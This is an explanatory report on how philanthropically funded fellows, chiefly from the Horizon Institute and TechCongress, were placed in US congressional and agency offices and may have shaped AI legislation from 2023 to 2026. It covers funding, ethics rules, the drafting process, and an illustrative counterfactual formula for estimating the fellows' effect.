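# What philanthropically funded fellows changed in US AI legislation and agency work, 2023–2026

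## Who pays for the fellows, and how do they get into government offices?

In Washington, a policy fellow works full time in a government office for a fixed term while an outside organisation pays the salary or stipend. Scientific societies, companies and foundations have paid for fellows in Congress for decades. Since 2022, philanthropies that give partly to reduce catastrophic risks from AI ("safety-aligned funders") have joined them. The best known is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grants helped build the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and then pays them to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

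Whether these fellows changed anything depends on what would have happened if nobody had placed them (the counterfactual). The host office (the member's office, committee or agency unit that supervises a fellow) might have hired someone with similar knowledge or taken a fellow from another programme. This is called displacement, and only the difference between the two people counts as the fellow's effect. Work or expertise is additional when the office would not have had it without the placement. Showing that a fellow worked in an office while it wrote an AI bill is fairly easy. Finding a first-hand claim that the fellow shaped the bill is harder, and showing that the bill would otherwise have read differently is much harder.

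### Horizon's money and numbers

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, had earlier helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank funded largely by Open Philanthropy, Horizon's main donor. He had seen technical people fail to get policy jobs because employers thought them risky hires. As he explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he had no nonprofit of his own, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate Horizon as a trial fellowship and put almost $3 million into the 2022 class, while he ran it independently.

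Open Philanthropy announced 15 people in that first class of what it then called its Technology Policy Fellowship. Ten went to think tanks. Three went to agencies: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Pentagon's policy office and the Department of Health and Human Services. The other two went to Congress, one to Senator Martin Heinrich's office and one to the Senate Commerce Committee's subcommittee on space and science. Five of the 15 fellows worked on biosecurity rather than AI, and three of the AI specialists were placed in government.

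*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico in October 2023, reported that Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal and the House Science Committee also had one each, according to the article. These placements alone don't show that the fellows influenced policy. Young's spokesperson said his fellow worked on biosecurity and had little part in AI policy, and Heinrich's said the fellow in his office always worked under senior aides.

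After the trial, Open Philanthropy gave launch grants to the new, separate nonprofit. Granted AI, a site that compiles foundations' tax filings, lists $11.8 million in general support for Horizon in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The largest other foundation grant on its list is $125,000. For 2024, Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, another compilation of filings, shows about $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both charities manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor recommends grants but the public filing names only the charity. The stated purpose of the larger grant is "health". The filings don't show whether the $10.9 million came from people worried about AI risk, people with other interests, or some of each.

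Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turns down donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes from the fellowship. He also said that Horizon takes no policy positions. Critics doubt that these safeguards are enough, but donors did give the money as general support rather than as payment for a named bill.

Published counts of Horizon's fellows differ. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated assessment by a charity evaluator, reports more than 50 fellows in policy roles. In early 2026, Horizon counted "more than 80" fellows with full-time placements since 2022 in one job advert, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, and claimed in another, *Program Director*, to have helped over 100 experts into roles through the fellowship. By the summer, its call for the 2027 class described a community of over 100 fellows and alumni.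 The figure of 80 is the narrowest because it covers only people who have received a placement. The larger figures may include people selected but not yet placed, though neither advert explains the gap. Horizon also runs a part-time Career Accelerator, begun in April 2025, whose participants are not fellows and should not be included in any of these figures.

None of the totals separates government from think tanks, or AI from biotechnology, so they don't show how many AI specialists went into government. If the first class's ratio held, about 16 of 80 placements would be AI specialists inside the government. The true number is probably higher, since the placements Politico found in 2023 suggest a shift toward Congress, but it is still well short of 80.

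### From application to desk

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* describes Horizon's procedure for its 2027 class, which takes about a year from application to first day. Applicants choose one of three tracks (executive branch, Congress or think tank), answer written questions, interview, supply references and complete a short paid work test. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' experience and no doctorate, can go only to think tanks.

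Training runs from January to March, part time and online, so that fellows can keep their jobs. It covers how the federal government works, memo writing and policy analysis, and ends with a weekend in Washington where fellows meet people who work in the field. Matching takes place in April and May, when fellows decide which offices to approach. Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps with interview practice, but the office decides whom to take. Most fellows get more than one offer, and nearly all find a place. Placements start in the summer and last twelve months, with the possibility of a second term. Horizon pays the fellows, and the host office directs and supervises their work.

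In 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000, which Zwetsloot defended as high enough not to deter people but low enough not to attract anyone unwilling to live on a government salary later. The base for 2027 is $130,000, plus a $17,000 stipend in place of benefits. A new senior level, for people with around twelve years' experience or more, starts at $190,000, and Horizon expects these fellows to lead workstreams and advise senior officials. Horizon has also opened an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places experienced people in executive-branch offices as quickly as it can.

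Offices pay nothing toward a fellow's salary, so a near-perfect matching rate shows that they wanted free specialists, not that they would have paid for them or later followed their advice. Mutual choice also makes the fellows' effect harder to measure, because fellows who care about AI and offices busy with AI seek each other out. If offices with fellows then produce more AI bills than offices without, part of the difference existed before the fellows arrived.

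### The other programmes

TechCongress does similar work for Congress alone. Travis Moore, who had spent six years on a House Democrat's staff, founded it because he could not find experts to help with technology questions. He modelled it on a fellowship that brings health professionals to Congress. According to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes*, from February 2026, TechCongress had placed 140 people by its eleventh year. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* gives a total of 95, which looks out of date.

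TechCongress fellows spend three weeks learning legislative procedure and meeting companies, academics and civil society groups, then three weeks finding an office. They serve for roughly a year. Roll Call counted 16 people in the class of 2026, while TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 placements, with ten in members' personal offices and five on committees. Nine of those fellows have portfolios that explicitly include AI. Another works on export controls and semiconductors for the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Senator Mike Rounds, who had a Horizon fellow in 2023, has a TechCongress fellow working on AI in 2026.

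The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has the oldest of these programmes. It has sent scientists to Congress since the 1970s and now also places fellows in executive agencies. Its fellowships cover every field of science, not only AI. Other scientific societies choose and pay their own congressional fellows but use the AAAS orientation. IEEE-USA, the American arm of the engineers' institute IEEE, pays its fellows a $95,000 stipend and $5,000 for relocation, according to its *General Information*. The fellows are not employees of IEEE or Congress.

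The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, runs an AI policy fellowship for conservatives, which aims to build a group of them who know the subject. The fellowship is a part-time course, so its participants do not count here as fellows, meaning people whom an outsider pays to work in a government office. The foundation is also one of the think tanks that host Horizon fellows, so Horizon pays for some of its staff.

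The programmes are financially connected because Horizon also makes grants. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, from Impala's database of charitable giving, lists $240,000 to TechCongress, $150,000 to AAAS and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists. Since Good Ventures is Horizon's largest identifiable donor, some support from safety-aligned funders has very likely reached TechCongress and AAAS, if only indirectly. If an office that took a Horizon fellow would otherwise have taken one from TechCongress, that shows Horizon was replaceable in that office, but not quite that safety-aligned money was, because some of that money may have helped pay for the TechCongress fellow.

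### The law that lets an outsider pay

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 provides for temporary postings, called IPA assignments, between federal agencies and state governments, universities and certain other outside organisations. Its definition of a federal agency, in section 3371 of title 5 of the US Code, covers executive agencies, the courts and some of Congress's support bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but not members' offices or committees. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* is therefore wrong to attribute fellows' placements in congressional offices, and not just those in agencies, to the Act.

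An exception in House ethics rules allows fellows to work there. House Rule 24 bars "unofficial office accounts", meaning private money on top of a member's official allowance. In 1977 a select committee extended the ban to free labour because it saw no logical difference between a gift of services and a gift of cash. It exempted educational programmes, and the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) still allows fellowships under that exemption. The programme must mainly benefit the fellow, not the office, and must not give special interests an undue advantage. Members may not raise money for programmes that place people in their own offices, but the Ethics Committee told them in a June 1990 letter that they may choose whom they take.

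This legal footing is in tension with the reason donors give for paying. The House treats a fellow as a kind of student, while Horizon and TechCongress see an expert whom the office badly needs. Proof that fellows transform an office's output would also come close to proving that the office was the main beneficiary, which the exemption is supposed to exclude. Horizon's fellows also fit the manual's definition only loosely. The manual defines a fellow as someone in a mid-career programme who still draws their usual pay from a sponsoring employer, but Horizon's fellows generally leave their employers and the programme pays them.

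The exemption matters most to personal offices. Agencies may lend employees to a committee for up to a year, but the House Ethics Committee notes that no comparable law lets agencies lend them to a member's personal staff. A fellowship is therefore one of the few ways a personal office can add a full-time specialist without spending its own allowance.

Executive agencies can bring in fellows through IPA assignments or under other legal authorities, so a fellow's presence in an agency does not by itself show an IPA assignment. Some authority is necessary because section 209 of title 18, a criminal statute, generally forbids executive-branch employees to take outside pay for their government work.

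The conflict-of-interest rules vary with the host:

- In the House, a fellow may not take on duties that bring the sponsor any direct or indirect benefit beyond the fellow's own education. The manual's example is a drug company's scientist, who may serve on the Science Committee's staff but may not work on a bill that would directly benefit the company. Fellows must also follow the House code of conduct and its gift rule. The House Ethics Committee concedes, though, that it technically cannot enforce House rules against people who are not House employees, and it advises offices to get the fellow's agreement to behave.
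- In the Senate, a fellow may not work on issues "related to the interest of the individual company or industry" that pays, and must avoid even the appearance of a conflict. The words come from the Senate's own manual, which the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight quotes in POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*. It falls to the senator to watch for breaches.
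- In an agency, an IPA assignee comes under section 208 of title 18, which makes it a crime to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter that affects one's own financial interests or those of an outside employer.

TechCongress adds a private rule, a signed statement from each fellow that no competing interest stands in the way.

All of these provisions are easiest to apply to a sponsor who stands to make money. A foundation that wants stricter rules for AI developers has a policy goal but usually no financial stake in the outcome. Horizon's critics and defenders disagree about whether such a goal is a conflict of interest. The House wording, which includes "indirect benefit", is more open to the critics' reading than the federal statute is.

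The Senate requires more disclosure than the House. Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, a fellow who works full time for more than 90 days must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The supervising senator must publicly report the source and rate of pay of any fellow who serves more than four weeks on outside money, though the source reported may be Horizon rather than Horizon's donors. Fellows paid above a set threshold also file financial disclosures. That threshold was $132,552 in 2021 (Senate Ethics Committee, 2021), just above the base pay of an ordinary Horizon fellow in the 2027 class and far below that of a senior one. Under the House manual, the sponsor need only be willing to acknowledge its sponsorship in writing. According to POGO's *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, neither chamber enforces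 its rules well.

### How a bill moves through an office

A fellow's opportunities depend on the kind of office. A personal office serves one senator or representative, and its few legislative aides divide up every subject the member votes on. A fellow with a computer science degree may be the only person there who has trained a model. Committee staff work for the chair or for the ranking member, who leads the minority side. They cover a narrower field and have more power over the text of bills, because the chair decides which bills get a hearing and a vote. Agency staff carry out statutes through regulations, guidance, contracts and technical standards, and they comment on draft bills when Congress asks.

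When a senator wants the government to test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, an aide or fellow writes a memo of a page or two on the problem, the existing law, the options and the likely opponents. The senator, or the legislative director on the senator's behalf, picks an option. The aide then sends instructions to Legislative Counsel, the nonpartisan lawyers in each chamber who write bill text for members' offices. The lawyers ask about details the memo left open, such as which agency is responsible, which models are covered, who decides that, and what the deadline and penalty are. They may exchange several drafts with the aide. Technical knowledge probably matters most at this stage, since the definition of a covered model determines which companies have to comply.

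Next the office looks for cosponsors, preferably including one from the other party, and negotiates the wording with their staff. The senator introduces the bill and it goes to a committee, where most bills get no further. If the chair takes it up, the committee may hold a hearing and then a markup, the session at which members debate amendments and vote. Before the markup, the chair's staff often prepare a substitute that replaces the whole text. At this stage, committee staff who have never met the fellow may cut or keep a sentence the fellow wrote in a personal office. To become law, the bill must still pass both chambers with the same text and, normally, be signed by the president. Provisions that could not pass on their own are often added to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence bill.

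The public record names members of Congress but hardly ever their staff, and Legislative Counsel keeps its exchanges with offices confidential. To credit a fellow with a clause, a researcher needs memos, successive drafts or interviews, and has to consider which of these they would expect to find if each rival explanation were true. Social scientists call this method process tracing.

Fellows also have little time to see a bill become law, because a typical placement lasts about one year and a Congress lasts two. TechCongress warns applicants that fellows rarely get a bill passed during their time. It says they spend most of their days reading legislation, meeting interested parties and advising other staff, with some work on hearings and oversight letters. Its early-career fellows for 2027 finish in October, or in mid-November with an extension. They will probably leave before the NDAA passes,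 since Congress has usually passed it in December in recent years.

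## Would the office have found someone else?

Suppose a member of the House wants a bill on testing AI models, and a Horizon fellow spends a year working on it. Without the fellow, the office could have dropped the bill or given it to a legislative aide who already covered technology and several other subjects. It could also have hired a specialist, or taken a fellow from TechCongress, AAAS or another programme.

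If the office would have dropped the bill without the fellow, all of the fellow's work on it is additional. If an aide would have taken it over, the office would still have had a bill, though probably a less technical one, and the aide would have had less time for other subjects. A hired specialist or another programme's fellow might have done nearly the same work, in which case the placement changed little beyond who wrote the memos.

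Offices without a specialist also get help from outside. In 2013, before he founded TechCongress, Travis Moore had to advise his boss, Representative Henry Waxman, on a cybersecurity bill. He needed to know what personally identifiable information was and what it meant for a company to anonymise data. He recalled in *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021) that he could find nobody on the congressional staff to explain it, so he asked a tech company's lobbyist.

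Aides who handle AI are often in the same position. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that Capitol Hill staff come to him because their boss wants to do something on AI but has given them no further direction. Companies are keen to brief these aides. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million between them, though Meta and Google lobby on much besides AI. In a 2015 article for Good Authority, Anthony Madonna and Ian Ostrander, political scientists who had been congressional fellows, argued that when Congress cuts its staff, lobbyists do the work for free. One defence contractor's lobbyist had claimed that a bill on Pentagon procurement contained "word-for-word adaptations" of the lobbyist's suggestions.

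Think tanks also advise offices, and some share the fellows' funders or host Horizon fellows. Without a fellow, an aide might call one of these think tanks and hear much the same advice, in which case the fellow changed less than it seems. The fellow probably changed more if the aide would otherwise have called a chip company.

### Putting numbers on displacement

A short formula combines these possibilities. For one provision that one fellow works on:

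effect per placement = (t1 − (1 − a) × t0) × b

- t1 is the chance that the fellow changes the provision, compared with an empty desk. An empty desk here means the office with its existing aides and its usual outside advisers, but nobody new.
- t0 is the same chance for the replacement, whether a hire or another programme's fellow.
- a is the chance that there would have been no replacement.
- b is the chance that the provision takes effect.

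The formula subtracts (1 − a) × t0, the change that the office would have got anyway. The desk counts as empty if the office would have dropped the bill, given it to an aide or relied on a lobbyist, and these alternatives affect the answer through t1.

The values in this example are invented. The fellow has a 10 percent chance of changing the provision (t1 = 0.10), and a replacement would have a 6 percent chance (t0 = 0.06). The chance of no replacement is 40 percent (a = 0.4), and the chance that the provision takes effect is 5 percent (b = 0.05). The replacement term is (1 − 0.4) × 0.06 = 0.036. Subtracting it from 0.10 leaves 0.064, and multiplying by 0.05 gives 0.0032 provisions changed per placement. Forty such placements would change 0.128 provisions on average, or about one for every 310 placements. A fellow who works on five provisions with the same odds would have five times the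 effect.

All of these values are assumed, not estimated. Nobody has measured t1 or t0 for AI fellows, and studies of ordinary congressional staff give only indirect guidance. The example helps show which unknowns matter most. The 40 placements would change 0.08 provisions if a replacement was certain (a = 0) and 0.20 if a replacement was impossible (a = 1). Even if we know nothing about displacement, the highest possible answer is only 2.5 times the lowest.

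How much this matters depends on how good the replacement would be. If t0 is 0.09, almost as high as the fellow's own figure, the result ranges from 0.02 to 0.20, depending on how likely it is that someone else would have come. If t0 is 0.01, the result ranges only from 0.18 to 0.20, so that likelihood hardly matters. The value of b matters at least as much, because it multiplies everything else. It is low for most bills, which die in committee, but high for a provision already in the final text of the NDAA, which is very likely to become law. If b were 0.5 instead of 0.05, the same 40 placements would change 1.28 provisions.

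So far we have assumed that the replacement wants roughly what the fellow wants. But the office might instead have hired someone who favoured weaker rules, such as a former industry lobbyist. To allow for this, t1 and t0 must each be the chance of moving the provision in the fellow's preferred direction minus the chance of moving it the other way. If the replacement is more likely to move it the other way, t0 is negative, and subtracting it increases the fellow's effect.

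| Chance of no replacement (a) | Provisions changed by 40 placements if t0 = 0.06 | Provisions changed if t0 = −0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.128 | 0.272 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

When t0 is negative, displacement increases the effect, so a fellow who keeps an opponent out of the job accomplishes more than one who fills a job nobody else wanted. People who think the fellows made no difference and people who think they captured the process may disagree sharply about the same placement partly because they have different replacements in mind. The formula also doesn't measure whether a change was good, so a large effect could be a harmful one.

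Averages can mislead here too, because the offices that could most easily find a replacement are often the ones whose provisions become law. If 20 placements are in powerful committees, where a is 0.1 and b is 0.09, and 20 are with little-known members, where a is 0.7 and b is 0.01, the averages of a and b are still 0.4 and 0.05, but the total drops from 0.128 to about 0.10. Offices that would never have paid for a specialist may also give a free specialist little to do, so t1 may be low where a is high.

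### Could the office have hired someone?

The law leaves House offices little room for an extra specialist. A member may employ up to 18 permanent staff and four others, who must be paid interns, part-time, temporary or shared staff, or people on unpaid leave, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Members' Congressional Handbook* (2023). The limit of 18 dates from 1975, as Sara Buettner-Connelly noted in a master's project, *The Policy and Public Management Residency Program* (2019). Temporary staff can normally stay for only 90 days a year, and members may not hire consultants. Fellows do not count toward the limit, so an office with 18 permanent employees could take a fellow at once but would have to wait for a vacancy before giving a specialist a permanent full-time job.

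Offices could get around this more often by sharing staff. House rules let several offices employ the same person, so three members interested in AI could split one specialist's salary. At the $130,000 Horizon will pay its 2027 class, each would pay about $43,000 a year.

Money was less of an obstacle in 2023 than it is now. House members have had an average of about $1.93 million a year since 2023 to run their offices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Members' Representational Allowance* (2026). In 2023 the average office spent 93.8 percent of its allowance, which left about $120,000. An office that hires someone pays only the salary, because health insurance and pension contributions come from another account. Most Horizon fellows then had a base salary of $105,000, so on paper the average office could have afforded someone at that salary. By 2025 the average remainder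 had fallen to about $96,000, while Horizon's pay rose to $113,000 for the class of 2026.

Much of that remainder is a safety margin. Members must pay for any overspending themselves and cannot carry unspent money into the next year, so a careful office manager aims to finish slightly under budget. Only 8 percent of members left more than a tenth of their allowance unspent in 2025.

Offices do have some choice about the rest. In 2025 they spent about 6 percent of their allowances, or some $116,000 each, on printing and postal mail, much of it for constituents. That would nearly have covered a technologist's salary of $130,000. They spent another 71 percent, about $1.37 million each, on staff pay. Spread over 18 people, this comes to $76,000 each, so the technologist would have earned far more than most colleagues. An office manager might find that difficult to defend even if the office had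 the money.

In 2022 the House raised each member's allowance by 21 percent, or about $317,000 on average. Based on the average shares that the Congressional Research Service reports, staff pay rose by roughly $207,000 per office, and the average office still finished the year with almost $180,000 unspent. The accounts don't show how much went to raises rather than new jobs, or to technologists rather than other staff. Still, the figures suggest that lack of money was not the only reason offices had no AI specialists when Horizon's first fellows arrived. These figures cover only the House. Senators have separate, generally larger accounts, and agencies' alternatives to fellows depend on hiring rules and the recent cuts to the federal workforce.

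Higher salaries in industry make it harder for Congress to hire. AI companies offer pay and stock that Congress cannot match, and the firms that lobby Congress also pay more than it does, though by less. An aide who learns enough about AI to be useful to Congress can soon earn more elsewhere. The median Washington lobbyist earned about $180,000 in 2012, and the median for those with a background in government was $300,000, according to figures that Buettner-Connelly took from the political scientist Lee Drutman.

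Still, plenty of technologists will accept lower pay. Moore told the House committee that 865 of them had applied to TechCongress over the previous year, some willing to give up more than $100,000. He estimated that fewer than 20 of nearly 3,500 legislative staff had a background in technology. In his view, this was because congressional jobs go to former interns and campaign workers, and a mid-career engineer has no obvious way in. Moore runs a programme that offers such a way in, so he has an interest in this explanation. But even if the true number of technologists was three times as high as his estimate, very few offices had hired one by 2021. An office that lost its AI fellow in 2023 would probably not have hired a comparable person within the year, although AI had become more pressing by then.

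### Could it have taken another programme's fellow?

The more likely substitute was another fellow, who would also have been free to the office. The U.S. Senate's (2026) list of outside fellowship and internship programmes has nearly 100 entries, including 20 under science and technology. Excluding a duplicate, a student internship and a second listing for TechCongress leaves 17 programmes, one of which is Horizon. Most send people from a single discipline, such as chemistry, meteorology, nuclear engineering or veterinary medicine. The closest substitutes for an AI specialist are TechCongress, AAAS, IEEE-USA, the American Mathematical Society and a joint fellowship of several statistical, mathematical and computing societies. A good physicist could learn a lot about AI policy in a year, but would arrive knowing less about AI than a machine learning engineer.

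The programmes are also small. Roll Call counted 140 TechCongress placements by the programme's 11th year, or about 13 a year, for 535 members and dozens of committees. TechCongress could have supplied a replacement for any one Horizon fellow in Congress, but hardly for all of them at once.

Horizon's own account of demand also supports this, though less strongly than it seems to. In its advertisement for the 2026 class, which the job site Rise reposted as *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, Horizon again reported several offers for most fellows. That could happen even if every office that wanted a fellow got one. Suppose ten offices are competing for ten fellows. If each office makes an offer to its favourite, gets turned down and tries the next person, several fellows will have had two or three offers by the end, and every office will have a fellow. To measure unmet demand, Horizon would have to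 publish how many offices made an offer and ended up with nobody.

Some unmet demand is still likely, because an office can't count on getting a fellow just by asking. Fellows choose their offices at Horizon and, according to the American Political Science Association's *Congressional Fellowship Placements*, in the association's own programme, one of the older ones. People who want to work on AI law will tend to prefer a senator who leads on AI to a new member of the House with no relevant committee seat. The three senators closest to Chuck Schumer on AI, who all had Horizon fellows in 2023, were therefore likely to attract other programmes' fellows too. Mike Rounds, one of the three, now has a TechCongress fellow, which makes it plausible, though it doesn't prove, that he could have had one in 2023.

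A House committee could also have borrowed an expert from a federal agency, usually without having to reimburse the agency, as the House Ethics Committee explains.

The illustrative 40 percent chance of finding no one else is probably too low for an ordinary House office. Such an office had little prospect of hiring a technologist, and few fellows would have made it their first choice. It may well be too high for a prominent senator or an important committee.

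The answer changes again for Congress as a whole. If Horizon had never existed and Rounds had taken a TechCongress fellow in 2023, some other office would have lost one, because TechCongress would still have had the same number of fellows that year. Neither applicants nor willing offices appear to be in short supply, so money largely determines how many fellows there are, and without Horizon's money there would have been fewer. The unfilled position would probably have been in a less sought-after office, where a provision had a smaller chance of becoming law. Displacement is therefore smaller for Congress as a whole than for the typical prominent host office, but the position that would have gone unfilled is also less valuable.

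### Do free fellows delay permanent hiring?

Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, accepts that privately funded fellowships do good, especially when they lead technical people to stay in government. But he objects to Congress relying on the private tech sector for brainpower "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself," as he put it to Transformer.

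Congress could afford to hire its own specialists. Forty of them at $130,000 each would cost $5.2 million a year, about 0.6 percent of the $850 million that the House set aside for members' office allowances in 2026. The House spends four times as much on intern pay. Congress has also shared experts before, through the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. Over 23 years the office produced some 750 reports at the request of committee chairs, under a board with equal numbers from each party. Congress closed it in the 1990s, when it cost $22 million a year. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks a modern equivalent would cost closer to $100 million. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar calls the team "better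 than nothing" but not a full replacement.

But the counterfactual depends on what Congress would have done, and Kosar himself says Congress doesn't seem to want to do this. Voters are part of the reason. Madonna and Ostrander analysed a 2014 survey of nearly 1,000 people, in which 92 percent of those with an opinion agreed that Congress had too many staff. Only 2 percent of those with an opinion on the trend thought staff numbers had fallen over the previous 20 years, though committee staffs had shrunk a great deal. A member who votes for more staff gives an opponent an easy line of attack, while a fellow costs the taxpayer nothing.

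Free fellows could therefore affect hiring in two ways. They may relieve just enough pressure for Congress to keep putting off the decision, or they may show offices what a technologist can do, so that members want one permanently. Moore argued for the second. In 2021 he told the House committee that Congress was hiring technical staff, including several former TechCongress fellows, though he gave no number. He also pointed to a fellowship Congress had authorised in the NDAA for 2020. Senators Tom Cotton and Jeanne Shaheen wrote the provision and, by Moore's account, modelled it on TechCongress. It lets the Defense Department pay people with scientific and technical training to work for a year in the department or in a congressional office that deals with national security.

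This is good evidence that members valued the idea, but weaker evidence that fellowships lead to permanent jobs, because Congress created another temporary fellowship, paid for by another branch of government. The host office still gets a specialist without spending its own allowance and still loses that person after a year. Moore's hires are more relevant, but some former fellows might have gone to work in Congress anyway, and an office that hires its fellow may have passed over another candidate.

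The history of House interns is a mildly encouraging parallel, because years of free labour did not stop the House from eventually funding their pay. Until 2019, members who wanted to pay interns had to use their office allowance, and many interns worked for nothing. The House then created a separate fund, which has grown from $8.8 million to $20.6 million a year. But the change took decades and followed public criticism that unpaid internships shut out people without family money, and similar public pressure is unlikely on behalf of AI specialists with six-figure salaries.

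House ethics rules do little to prevent a fellow from taking the place of paid staff. An office may accept a volunteer only if the volunteer does not take over the regular duties of paid employees. In one of the House Ethics Committee's examples, a member has to turn away a retiree who offers to answer phones two days a week. The committee applies no such test to fellows, though it does cite a general warning from a 1997 investigative subcommittee that members should not let outside help improperly replace or supplement the work of official staff. An office that left a technology post vacant and relied on fellows year after year would seem to go against that warning, but would not clearly break a rule.

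The formula can also include later hiring. Suppose that hosting a fellow makes the office 20 percentage points less likely to employ a specialist the following year, and that this specialist would have had the same 6 percent chance of changing a provision as the replacement. The loss is 0.2 × 0.06 × 0.05, or 0.0006, which offsets about a fifth of the fellow's 0.0032. If hosting a fellow instead makes a hire 20 points more likely, the gain is the same size. Either figure could be two or three times as large, since a permanent employee may stay for several years. Under these assumptions, the effect on later hiring matters, but it would have to be strong and lasting to outweigh the fellow's direct effect.

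A researcher could test this by checking whether an office put a technologist on its payroll after its fellow left. The House publishes its payments every quarter and has offered them as spreadsheets since 2016. The right comparison would be with offices whose offers fellows turned down, because those offices wanted the help just as much. Horizon and TechCongress know which offices these were. The House could make the task easier by keeping a public register of fellows, their hosts and their original funders, as Moore recommended in the same testimony.

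### The fellow's effect and the funder's

Everything so far concerns the difference a fellow made. Open Philanthropy may have made less difference by paying, since another donor might have funded the same fellow to do the same work. If there was a 25 percent chance of that, Open Philanthropy's share of the illustrative 0.128 provisions would be 0.096.

It seems unlikely that anyone else would have paid for Horizon's early classes. Open Philanthropy funded a trial that did not yet have an organisation behind it, and no other recorded foundation grant was close in size to Good Ventures' 2023 grant. Another donor able to give enough may have existed, but the tax filings don't show one.

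Horizon may have been easier to replace than its funder. If Remco Zwetsloot had taken another job, Open Philanthropy could have offered the money for the trial class to TechCongress, which already had a training course and contacts in dozens of offices. Some of the same people might then have worked in the same offices as TechCongress fellows, but they would mostly have gone to Congress because TechCongress doesn't place fellows in agencies.

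A donor who gives to Horizon today faces a different counterfactual question, which is whether other funders will give less as a result. In its assessment, Founders Pledge cautiously argues that extra money can buy extra impact "without necessarily displacing other funders", though it recommends charities to donors and so is hardly neutral. The claim is true if Horizon uses the gift to place more fellows. If Coefficient Giving cuts its own funding by the same amount, the number of fellows stays the same, and the new donor has in effect paid for whatever Coefficient does with the savings.

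No one outside Horizon knows who made the gifts it received through donor-advised funds in 2024. If those donors were new to the field, safety-aligned funders had become less essential to Horizon within two years of starting it. If they were the same funders giving through a different channel, Horizon still relied on them about as much as before.

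## How much do congressional staff change what Congress produces?

The nearest evidence on how often an AI fellow changes a provision comes from research on ordinary congressional staff, and there is less of it than one might expect. According to LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker*, Congress usually cuts staff in every office at once, which leaves no unaffected offices for comparison. The article relies on a rare exception from 1995, when the House abolished its legislative service organisations (caucuses with their own staff) and only the members who led them lost that help. Most other researchers have compared offices that hire different people or followed staff who change jobs.

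### Following staff from one office to another

The most ambitious of these studies, Kao and Ji's July 2025 working paper *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, used House payroll records from 2016 to 2022 to follow about 2,800 personal staff who moved between offices. It concluded that staff account for at least 40 percent of the gap between offices that write more bills than the median and offices that write fewer.

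A busy office may have a driven member or good aides, and its total output doesn't show which. But suppose an aide moves from office A to office B, after which A produces three fewer bills a quarter and B produces three more. The three bills seem to have travelled with the aide. If output in both offices stays the same, the aide probably made little difference. Kao and Ji estimated this for all the movers together, with an equation that in words is:

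bills from an office in a quarter = sum of its staff's individual effects + the office's own effect + an effect common to all offices that quarter + error

The office's own effect covers the member and anything else that doesn't change, such as a committee chair the member held throughout. To calculate the staff share, Kao and Ji compared two groups of offices and divided the difference in their total staff effects by the difference in their output. As an invented example, if one office produces 20 bills a quarter and another produces 10, and their staffs contribute 8 and 4, then staff explain 4 of the 10 bills in the gap, or 40 percent. This percentage describes differences between offices, not the share of all bills that staff are responsible for.

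The staff share also includes the effect of anything an aide brings from job to job. If a lobbyist gives draft bills to the same aide in each job, those bills are counted as part of the aide's effect. Help from a fellow's think tank contacts would likewise be counted as part of the fellow's effect.

The term "bills written" overstates what the study measured. Kao and Ji counted every bill that had the member as an original cosponsor, meaning the member's name was on it at introduction. A member can become an original cosponsor by agreeing to support a colleague's bill, even if the member's office drafted none of it. The average office in the study had 16.3 such bills a quarter. Members introduced 10,564 House bills in the 118th Congress (2023–2024), according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, which is only about three per member per quarter.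 Most of the bills the study counts for an office are therefore other members' bills that the office signed on to. Signing on also takes staff work, but not the same work as writing a bill.

### Did the staff cause the difference?

To check whether good aides were moving to offices that were already improving, Kao and Ji looked at output in the quarters before and after each person's first move. They estimated everyone's effects from odd-numbered quarters and tracked the moves in even-numbered ones, to avoid testing the estimates on the data that produced them. They found no sign that output drifted toward the level of the aide's next office before the move. In the quarter of the move, it jumped by about 60 percent of the difference between the two offices, then stayed roughly level. That jump is the office's share of the difference, and the remaining 40 percent or so is the staff share.

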